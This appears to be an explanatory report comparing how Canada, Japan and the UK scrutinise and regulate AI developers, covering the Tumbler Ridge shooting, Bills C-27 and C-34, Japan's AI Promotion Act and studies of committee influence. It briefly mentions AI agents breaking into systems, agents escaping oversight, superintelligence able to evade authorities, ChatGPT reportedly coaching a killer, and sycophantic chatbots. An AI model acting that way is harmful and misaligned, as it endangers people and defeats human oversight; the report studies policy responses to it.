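Brassard's position became useful after 29 October 2026, when Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that the government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. Patrick Pichette, who ran the government's new digital agency, had sat on Cohere's board. He told MPs he would withdraw from decisions about the company and was setting up a blind trust. Western Standard's *Conservatives seek ethics probe into Carney's $1.6 billion AI deal* reports that the Conservatives planned to ask Brassard's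 committee for an inquiry. A chair can publicize such a request, but the committee still has to vote for it.

### A veto that senators don't use

The governor general appoints Canada's 105 senators on the prime minister's advice, and they can stay until they turn 75. Since 2016 an independent board has suggested names, and most senators now belong to groups with no formal link to a party in the Commons. In law the Senate is stronger than the House of Lords. Canada has no equivalent of the Parliament Acts for ordinary bills, so a bill fails if the Senate refuses to pass it.

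Canada's senators seldom hold out against the elected House of Commons. In 2018 they made dozens of amendments to the bill that legalised cannabis, including one to let provinces ban people from growing it at home. MPs rejected that amendment and about a dozen others, and the Senate then passed the bill without them. Both senators and the government know that an unelected chamber has a weaker claim to overrule MPs. If senators did hold out, the constitution allows a prime minister to ask for four or eight extra senators, as Brian Mulroney did in 1990 to pass a sales tax.

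The Senate is more active in asking questions. After the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, a senator used question time to raise OpenAI's failure to tell the police about the killer's account, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2026). The Senate then arranged for all its members to question the AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 14 April. The Senate of Canada's *Motion to Resolve into Committee of the Whole to Consider Artificial Intelligence* (2026) limited the session to 75 minutes, including his opening remarks.

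### The law that Canada nearly had

Canada tried to pass a general AI law earlier than most countries. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's minority government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm or face large fines. The bill left ministers to define "high-impact" later by regulation, and the official enforcing the act would have worked in the industry minister's department.

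The Commons industry committee began studying the bill in September 2023 and heard from its critics at length. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, responded that November by proposing amendments that listed the kinds of system he meant to regulate, such as those used in hiring and health care. He also added duties for general-purpose AI, which would have brought frontier developers clearly within the act. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon sent witnesses to the committee in February 2024.

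The technology lawyer Barry Sookman was still arguing against the bill in June 2026, when the same committee was studying AI again. He complained that ministers had not consulted the public and had given one ministry all the authority (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). He described AIDA as "just an outline of a bill with everything being left to regulation", which took the decision about AI policy away from Parliament.

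British peers saw the same problem in the government's chatbot power, and it is a good objection to the original text. Champagne's amendments would have answered part of it. Sookman's other argument, that unusual rules would make foreign companies slower to offer their products in Canada, applies to almost any law a medium-sized country might pass. Even he thought caution was warranted for frontier systems that could cause a catastrophe.

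The committee started with the privacy part of the bill and never reached AIDA's clauses. On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and every unfinished government bill with it. The House could have revived C-27 in the next session, but an election came first, and Carney's government did not bring AIDA back.

AIDA lapsed when the prime minister ended the session for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. The government lacked a majority that could have hurried the bill through before then. Even if it had passed, AIDA might not have made much difference at Tumbler Ridge, because the government expected to need about two years after passage for consultation and regulations. Most of the bill's duties would probably not have applied by February 2026.

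### Ministers call OpenAI to Ottawa

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged it and staff reviewed it. They decided the case did not meet their threshold for telling the police.

Solomon appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics five days before the shooting, as part of a study of AI and its regulation (*Evidence*, 2026). After the shooting, he dealt with OpenAI himself. CNA's *Canada summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after school shooting* quotes him as saying on 23 February that he had "summoned" the company's senior safety team. A minister has no legal power to summon anyone, but the team met him and three other ministers the next day.

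The promises came two days after that. In a letter to Solomon, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O’Leary (2026), undertook to:

- keep strengthening the company's rules for referring users to the police;
- set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement;
- direct distressed users to help near where they live;
- get better at detecting people who open a new account after a ban.

She disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. She also wrote that the company would have referred the first account to the police under its newer rules. OpenAI had changed its own rules several months before, and no Canadian law required it to.

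Sam Altman met Solomon on 4 March and agreed to provide a report on how OpenAI was learning to identify dangerous users, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). Solomon said he would also ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine the company's model.

Ministers had secured the chief executive's attention within a month of the shooting, which few legislative committees manage, but they found it harder to get information. On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", as CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reports. On 30 April he said that the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI". He wanted to see the information before regulating, according to Narcity's *Ottawa will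 wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*, so the company's pace of disclosure affected his own timetable.

A regulator with legal powers did not get the documents quickly either. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar. The company did not comply, so the commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and ordered it to produce the information in September. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

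OpenAI wrote its own promises to ministers and could interpret them generously. The commissioner, however, wanted specific records about a killing over which victims' families were suing the company. The order for those records still has an advantage over a promise, because a judge can uphold it.

A Canadian committee, like a British one, needs the House to enforce a summons and cannot compel a witness who is abroad. In May 2019 the ethics committee summoned Mark Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, to a hearing in Ottawa. Neither attended, and Facebook sent two policy staff instead. The committee, on which the governing Liberals then had a majority, agreed to serve a new summons if either ever entered Canada.

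### What followed in Parliament

On 10 June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would give social media companies and the makers of AI chatbots a "duty to act responsibly". Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for users in crisis, including cases involving violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

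The government had promised a bill on online harms anyway, but as late as 30 April it had not decided whether to include chatbots. The shooting probably helped settle this. The bill covers chatbots' effects on their users, but reports of its contents do not mention testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities or containing AI agents. AIDA's amended text might have covered both. Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist, thought the bill also needed to do more about chatbots that tell users what they want to hear.

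A new regulator would enforce the duty and could issue orders and fines. The cabinet would appoint its five members. Officials expected it to take 18 months to set up, and the culture minister, Marc Miller, would not give a date, according to Global News' *Miller says government moving quickly but no timeline for new digital regulator*. A law passed early in 2027 might therefore have no working regulator until the second half of 2028.

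On 29 September, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge killer, Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn. Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, could not tell whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new bill. C-34 was still before the Commons heritage committee on 19 November and had not reached the Senate, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

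In that committee, Conservatives pressed Miller about censorship and questioned a pediatrician about the bill's ban on social media for children under 16. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that Miller was open to "reasonable" amendments. The opposition was therefore pushing for lighter rules on speech, and a government with a majority could pass the chatbot duty without bargaining over it.

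Legree (2026), in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda*, found interest across the parties in a permanent committee on AI. Several committees had already studied AI separately, including the industry and ethics committees and a Senate committee on communications. A permanent committee would give MPs a chance to build some expertise, but the government would normally expect a majority on it.

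### Two thirds of the lower house in Tokyo

Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), led by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, won 316 of the 465 seats in the House of Representatives on 8 February 2026. Its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, won 36. In the upper house, the House of Councillors, the two parties had only about 120 of the 248 seats when they formed their coalition in October 2025. The next upper-house election is not due until 2028.

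In Japan, both houses must normally pass a bill. If the upper house rejects a bill or fails to vote on it within 60 days, Article 59 of the constitution lets the lower house pass it into law alone, with the votes of at least two thirds of the members present. Britain's Parliament Acts require only an ordinary majority, but they take two sessions. In January 2008 Japan's lower house overrode the upper house on the same day that it rejected a bill to let the navy resume refuelling other countries' warships in the Indian Ocean.

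With all 465 members present, a second vote needs 310 in favour, so the LDP could pass a bill without its partner and with six votes to spare. Members who stay away also matter, because they reduce the number present. If *s* of its members vote against the bill and *a* stay away, while everyone outside the party opposes it, the LDP wins as long as

3*s* + *a* ≤ 18

A rebel who votes against the party therefore does three times as much damage as one who stays away. The table uses the February results and excludes the Speaker, who does not normally vote.

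| Supporters of the bill | Rebels | For | Present | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDP alone | 6 vote against | 310 | 465 | 310 | Passes |
| LDP alone | 7 vote against | 309 | 465 | 310 | Fails |
| LDP alone | 18 stay away | 298 | 447 | 298 | Passes |
| LDP alone | 19 stay away | 297 | 446 | 298 | Fails |
| Both coalition parties | 42 vote against | 310 | 465 | 310 | Passes |
| Both coalition parties | 43 vote against | 309 | 465 | 310 | Fails |

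The LDP's two-thirds majority in the lower house was the first that any party had won on its own since the war, according to Qazinform's *Japan's ruling LDP wins over 2/3 lower house majority under PM Takaichi*. But the party's leaders were reluctant to use it to pass bills by a second vote. The Japan News' *Japan’s Ruling LDP Expresses Reservations about 2nd-Vote Passage of Bills* (2026) counts 18 occasions on which three earlier governments did so, and says they hesitated because it angered the opposition. The LDP's secretary general said that the party should not "force things through just by dint of numbers". He said this the day after an election, and such restraint would be harder during a dispute over a bill the prime minister badly wanted.

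The 60-day rule also gives the upper house some control over timing. *Lower House Passes Seat Cut Bill as Extension Eyed for Current Session* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the lower house passed a bill to cut its own seats, while the government considered extending the session. If the upper house didn't vote, the lower house would have to wait until about the end of January to treat the bill as rejected. When a session ends before the 60 days are up, delay alone can stop a bill.

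### A law that asks for cooperation

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The act set up a headquarters for AI strategy, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, and required the government to write a national plan and guidelines. The government can investigate cases where the misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice.

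Japan's AI act requires companies that develop or use AI to try to do so efficiently and creatively, and to cooperate with the government's policies. It has no penalty for a developer that refuses, and it does not require anyone to test a model, report an incident or show the government a system before release. A developer might still cooperate to stay on good terms with officials, on whom it may depend for contracts or permits. Japanese ministries have long relied on informal guidance that works this way.

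The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the government's bill without amendment. Committees in both houses attached resolutions asking ministers to pay attention to problems including sexual deepfakes. Such resolutions let opposition parties put a concern on record while supporting a bill. Ministers customarily promise to respect the resolutions, but these have no legal force.

The government did not dominate the lower house at that point. Shigeru Ishiba's coalition had won only 215 seats in October 2024, 18 short of a majority, so the bill needed opposition votes. The other parties together could have demanded compulsory incident reporting in return for their support, but enough of them accepted a law without it. Ministers wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI in, and few members of the Diet seem to have disagreed strongly enough to hold up the bill.

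The Diet has stronger powers to question companies than one might expect from the act. Article 62 of the constitution lets either house demand testimony and records. Under a 1947 law, a witness who refuses a formal summons without good reason can go to prison for up to a year. But committees usually issue a summons only when all parties agree, which gives the LDP a veto even in the house where it has no majority. Most outside witnesses come by invitation and do not testify under oath. The law could apply to staff at the Tokyo offices of OpenAI or Anthropic, but not to Altman or Amodei in California.

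Developers can also talk to Japanese legislators more comfortably through the LDP. The party's policy committees examine government bills before the cabinet approves them, so much of the bargaining is over by the time the Diet sees the text. When Altman spoke to the LDP's project team on AI in Tokyo in April 2023, opposition members had no right to question him. The AI Promotion Act gives Diet committees little reason to call a developer in, because it imposes hardly any duties that a company could be accused of breaking.

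| | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-house control | 174 of 343 seats in April 2026, and a gain of one in August | 316 of 465 seats for the LDP in February 2026, and 36 for its partner |
| Upper-house veto | Complete for ordinary bills, but senators rarely use it | Two thirds of the lower house can override it |
| Power to summon a foreign company | Committees can summon staff in Canada, and the House must enforce the order | Either house can summon staff in Japan, and refusal is a crime |
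| Binding duties enacted for AI developers | None specific to AI; Bill C-34 had not passed by mid-November 2026 | A duty to cooperate, with no penalty |

Whether a government had a majority does not explain these laws well. A minority government introduced Canada's most demanding AI bill, and the majority government that followed proposed something narrower. Japan passed its mild law when the opposition could have insisted on more, and Takaichi, who inherited that law, could push a strict one past the upper house. Two countries are too few to prove much, and one Canadian government worked before Donald Trump's return and the other after it, which may have mattered more than whether either had a majority. But in both countries, a change in what the government wanted would have made binding rules more likely than a stronger upper chamber would have.

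## How can anyone tell whether parliamentary scrutiny changed anything?

British ministers became much more willing to act on AI between July and November 2026. Members of both houses had asked for action all year, but it is hard to tell how much this contributed, because over the same months AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, AISI warned the prime minister, and some developers asked for rules themselves.

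### Influence that nobody records

Ministers seldom admit that Parliament changed their minds, because doing so makes them look weak and encourages more resistance. They usually present a concession as their own idea or as a response to events. They may also adopt a proposal years after rejecting it, when few people remember who made it.

Parliament can also influence a bill before the government publishes it. In the 1930s the political scientist Carl Friedrich described a "rule of anticipated reactions", by which people change their plans because of how they expect others to react. Suppose a department wants ten controversial clauses in a bill. It drops four because peers would probably defeat them, softens three after talking to backbenchers, and loses a vote on one of the remaining three. Someone counting defeats would credit Parliament with changing one clause, when it had changed eight.

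A committee can also look more influential than it is when its members anticipate the government's plans. Members want ministers to accept their recommendations, and they often know roughly what a department is planning. If they recommend something the department already intends to do, ministers will accept it, and the committee can claim credit for a change that would have happened anyway. Counting accepted recommendations also gives a request to "keep monitoring" a problem the same weight as a demand for a new regulator.

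The results therefore depend a good deal on what researchers count. In a 1993 study of committees' influence on environmental policy, summarised by Caygill, Hawes found that the government accepted 60% of recommendations. The figure for the report on small businesses by Byrne's committee was 17%, counting only full acceptance. Hawes thought that committees' influence was often indirect and could take a long time to appear.

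### Forty per cent of what?

Meg Russell and Meghan Benton tried to deal with these problems in *Selective Influence* (2011), a study of seven House of Commons select committees between 1997 and 2010. They tracked about 1,800 recommendations and interviewed people who had worked on or with the committees. They recorded the government's replies separately from what it later did, because ministers can accept a proposal and then do nothing, or reject it and quietly adopt it later.

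The government at least partly accepted about 40% of the recommendations addressed to it, and implemented a similar share. Russell and Benton also graded recommendations by how much each would change existing policy. Ministers were more likely to accept and carry out small changes, but about a third of the recommendations for significant changes also succeeded.

A third is a surprisingly high success rate for committees that cannot force anyone to act. The committees did not necessarily cause all those changes, since pressure groups or officials may have wanted them too. Russell and Benton thought the count also missed much of committees' influence, such as drawing attention to a neglected subject, exposing failures, and making officials more careful because they might have to explain themselves at a hearing.

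That last kind of influence is an example of Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions, and it does not always work. Caygill also cites a 2009 study by Tolley, which found that the government mostly ignored the views of the Joint Committee on Human Rights when drafting bills.

Russell and Benton's grading will be useful in January 2027, when the government replies to *Guardrails for growth*, the November report by Byrne's committee. Ministers could accept its recommendations to define unacceptable harms, improve incident reporting and protect whistleblowers, but refuse to create a regulator that can stop a release, which would leave developers free to decide what to release.

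### Who thought of the amendment first?

Ministers' amendments to bills nearly always pass, and amendments from other members nearly always fail. How strongly this shows that the executive dominates Parliament depends on who first proposed the changes in ministers' amendments. J. A. G. Griffith found in 1974 that many government amendments responded to earlier proposals from other parliamentarians, according to PSA Parliaments' *Legislation at Westminster* (2017).

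Russell later repeated this kind of work on a large scale with Daniel Gover, another political scientist. They traced 12 bills from the parliaments elected in 2005 and 2010 through both houses, analysed all 4,361 amendments that members and ministers proposed, and carried out more than 120 interviews (Russell and Gover, 2016, *The distinct faces of parliamentary power*). They also grouped amendments into "policy strands", which the Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of Parliament on legislation* defines as amendments at different stages that focus on the same issue. An MP's withdrawn amendment in committee and a minister's successful one in the House of Lords could therefore belong to one strand. The interviews helped the researchers check whether the MP had influenced the minister.

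Most government amendments were minor or technical, and ministers made most of the substantial ones in response to pressure from parliamentarians. The project's book, *Legislation at Westminster* (Russell and Gover, 2017), therefore rejected the idea that Parliament merely approves what the government proposes. *Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?* (Russell, Gover and Wollter, 2016) argued that the usual count overstates the government's success and other members' failure, and overlooks what happens before and after a bill goes through Parliament.

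In *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process* (2015), Russell and her colleagues pointed out that many members propose amendments they do not intend to become law. Ben Spencer's AI amendment in February 2026 may have been one of these, so counting its failure as a defeat could be a mistake.

The two methods give very different results for the cyber bill. On a simple count, every AI amendment from MPs and peers failed, and the government's only AI amendment succeeded. Parliament did rather better if Spencer's proposal on prevented failures, Baroness Harding's on near misses and the government's October promise to look at near misses count as a single strand. But the three share only a subject, and nobody has published interviews with officials like those Russell and Gover used to confirm a connection.

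Their research is limited here because it stops well before frontier AI became a political issue and measures influence on ministers, not on companies. Russell and Benton studied committees from before MPs began electing the chairs, a change that may have made committees bolder. The governments in Russell and Gover's sample all had much smaller majorities than the present one, so their ministers had more reason to worry about rebels. Interviewees may also exaggerate their own importance.

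The largest gap is in bills that have not been introduced. A study of 12 bills can show who changed them, but it would not cover Labour's promised AI bill.

### Five months of changing minds

Between July and the end of November 2026, ministers made two moves that need separate explanations. In October they proposed a clause on AI agents, and in November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee and principles for an international agreement. They still did not promise an AI bill.

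| Date in 2026 | Pressure on ministers | What ministers did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 July | Peers complain that the cyber bill neglects AI; Hugging Face discloses the attack | Said they would legislate "where we need to" |
| Early September | Peers propose AI amendments; OpenAI calls for mandatory rules | Rejected the amendments |
| Mid to late September | Human rights committee asks for an AI law; the public learns of the Australian Medicare breach | Proposed no AI bill |
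| 12 to 19 October | Developers give evidence to MPs; votes in the Lords approach | Announced and tabled the AI clause |
| 18 and 19 November | Byrne's committee reports; MPs debate AI risks | Made no immediate promise of a bill |
| Late November | Cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions; AISI's letter | Ordered an investigation; Burnham called the heads of two developers |
| 30 November | Liaison Committee questions Burnham | Announced the principles and the Cabinet committee |

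If parliamentary pressure was the main cause, ministers should have moved when they were about to lose votes, and on points that members had raised but few others had. Complaints alone cannot explain the timing, because they had been going on for so long. The following four interventions had no visible effect. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) asked for the promised bill in December and blamed "competing priorities" for the delay. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026) said in March that 20 months had produced "no bill, no consultation and very little comment". On 20 May an MP asked whether ministers would change the cyber bill because frontier models had become so good at finding software flaws, Westminster Brief records. A fortnight later a peer proposed that a committee of both houses examine an AI bill before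 its formal introduction, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

The October clause is different, because it came just before peers could defeat the government on the cyber bill. Ministers had also just promised to look at near misses, which Spencer and Harding had both raised. This is fairly good evidence that Parliament influenced the clause, or at least its timing.

Other parliamentary efforts that autumn came with no such threat. In September Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI able to evade or overpower the authorities and so seriously damage national security. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that Control AI drafted it. More than 70 MPs and peers had backed calls for a ban, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative and*. Even if all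 had been Labour MPs, they might have fallen short of the 84 rebels needed to defeat the government. Lawyers in Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* thought the bill was unlikely to get far without the government's support.

The case that Parliament influenced the government is weaker for November. Byrne's committee asked ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months and to include cooperation on safety assessments and incident reporting, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Burnham set out principles on both subjects 12 days after the committee's report. But Nation.Cymru reported that in September, two months before the committee's report, he was already planning to make AI the focus of his first speech to the United Nations and offering Britain as an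 "honest broker".

Other people had made similar suggestions. Dario Amodei proposed independent evaluators in his November essay, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had just called for more international cooperation to test new models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). When several people propose the same idea, its adoption is weak evidence that any one of them was responsible.

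Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone sees a 50% chance that the committee's report was the main cause of Burnham's announcement. If it was, he had a 90% chance of calling for independent checks, and if not, an 80% chance, because others were urging him to. His call raises their estimate only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose he had a 50% chance of also promising an AI bill if the report was the main cause, and a 10% chance otherwise. He did not promise one, which lowers the estimate to about 38%. The missing promise is stronger evidence than the call for checks because the bill was the committee's most distinctive request, while many others in the field also supported independent checks.

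### Breaches, advice and developers

If security incidents were the main cause, ministers would have reacted soon after news of one, with measures aimed at that kind of incident. The October clause is on the right subject, agents that escape oversight. Its timing fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because ministers went on refusing amendments for weeks afterwards. It fits the Medicare breach better, which became public in late September. Kanishka Narayan warned in October that a major attack like that breach was "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain, ITPro reported. Australia's government, which has a differently elected parliament, also moved towards compulsory rules that autumn, which makes it more likely that the incidents mattered in both countries.

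The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions explains only some of what Burnham announced in November. Self reported that Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, both clearly responses to the attack. But the attack does not explain why he spent so much of the session on AI systems that improve themselves. The unidentified attackers had apparently used AI as a tool, and nothing suggests that an AI system had escaped human control.

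AISI's letter is a much better explanation, because it warned about exactly this. But if the institute's advice was the main cause, ministers would probably have acted when its evidence changed. AISI had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months, ITPro reported. The King's Speech three months later still had no AI bill.

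The letter also reached Burnham only the weekend before the hearing, which was probably too late to prompt a new Cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 by itself. Private briefings over the previous weeks are a more likely cause, but their dates and contents are not public. A prime minister can also choose which advice to publish. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, was probably about right to think it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised".

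If developers influenced the government, its measures should be ones they had asked for or at least accepted. OpenAI called for mandatory rules five weeks before the government's clause, so the timing is consistent with influence. But in November Burnham asked less of developers than OpenAI and Anthropic had told MPs they wanted, and his principles left out Amodei's proposal to manage the pace of development. The companies' support probably made it easier for ministers to act, since nobody could easily accuse ministers of driving the industry away, but it was not enough to produce a law.

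The incidents probably determined the subject of the October clause, and the approaching votes in the Lords probably influenced its timing. In November, AISI and the cyberattack seem to have mattered most, while the Liaison Committee gave Burnham a deadline for having something to say. He may have stopped short of a bill because of concern about Washington. In September, more than 20 countries supported a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing before release, but Britain had not signed it. Nation.Cymru reported that Darren Jones thought the government wanted to stay aligned with the United States partly because AISI had special access to American models.

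The instruction ministers gave government lawyers to start drafting the AI clause could change this assessment, depending on its date. If they gave it in July or August, while still planning to refuse peers' amendments, the incidents mattered more than the Lords did. Parliament deserves more of the credit if the instruction came after peers had made their case in September.

### Did the companies do what they said?

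A company's promise to a committee matters if it goes beyond the company's existing policy, is specific enough for outsiders to check, and remains in place after the hearing. Few of the promises that developers made in 2025 and 2026 have so far met all three conditions.

| Promise to a committee | New? | Can outsiders check it? | Kept by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2025: attend future sessions | Yes, after it had declined one | Yes | Google DeepMind attended a different committee in October 2026 |
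| Developers, October 2026: not release unsafe models | No | No, because each company defines "unsafe" | Impossible to say |
| Anthropic, October 2026: withdraw a model if the evidence of danger is convincing | Unclear | Only if the evidence becomes public | No publicly known test |
| OpenAI in Australia, October 2026: report incidents before it knows all the facts | Yes | Yes, after another incident | No publicly known test |

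The only promise Google has clearly kept was to turn up. OpenAI's promise in Australia is more useful because a committee can compare it with how the company handled the Medicare breach, when it took about a month to tell the government after finding it. If OpenAI finds another breach, a committee can ask when it found the breach and when it told the government, and see whether the delay was shorter. The discovery date would still come from OpenAI, so the committee should also ask for internal messages or logs.

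A written promise without a deadline can be hard to enforce. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers pledged to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published safety information about it some weeks later. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused the company of breaking its pledge. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Because the pledge set no deadline for reporting, the parliamentarians had trouble proving that Google had broken it, though they could show that the company had been slow.

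Scrutiny can also change a company's policies before a hearing. Byrne sent his questions to developers several weeks before the October hearing, so a company could have changed a policy in that time to avoid an awkward exchange. Looking only at what its witness promised would miss such a change. Comparing the company's published policies from before the invitation, on the day of the hearing and six months later would give better evidence, although lawsuits, customers and foreign regulators might explain the same changes.

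### A checklist for the next inquiry

- Before the first hearing, save copies of the government's commitments and the companies' safety policies.
- Sort the committee's recommendations by how much they would change, and judge the biggest ones separately.
- Look for a request that only the committee made. If ministers adopt it, that is much better evidence than a principle everyone supports.
- List the incidents, official warnings and votes that came between the request and the change.
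- Follow withdrawn and defeated amendments into the other house, in case a minister brings the idea back.
- Check whether a new rule requires anything of developers yet, or only gives ministers a power.
- For each company promise, write down a deadline and the evidence that would show whether the company had kept it.
- Look again after six months and after two years, because some promises lapse and some rejected ideas return.
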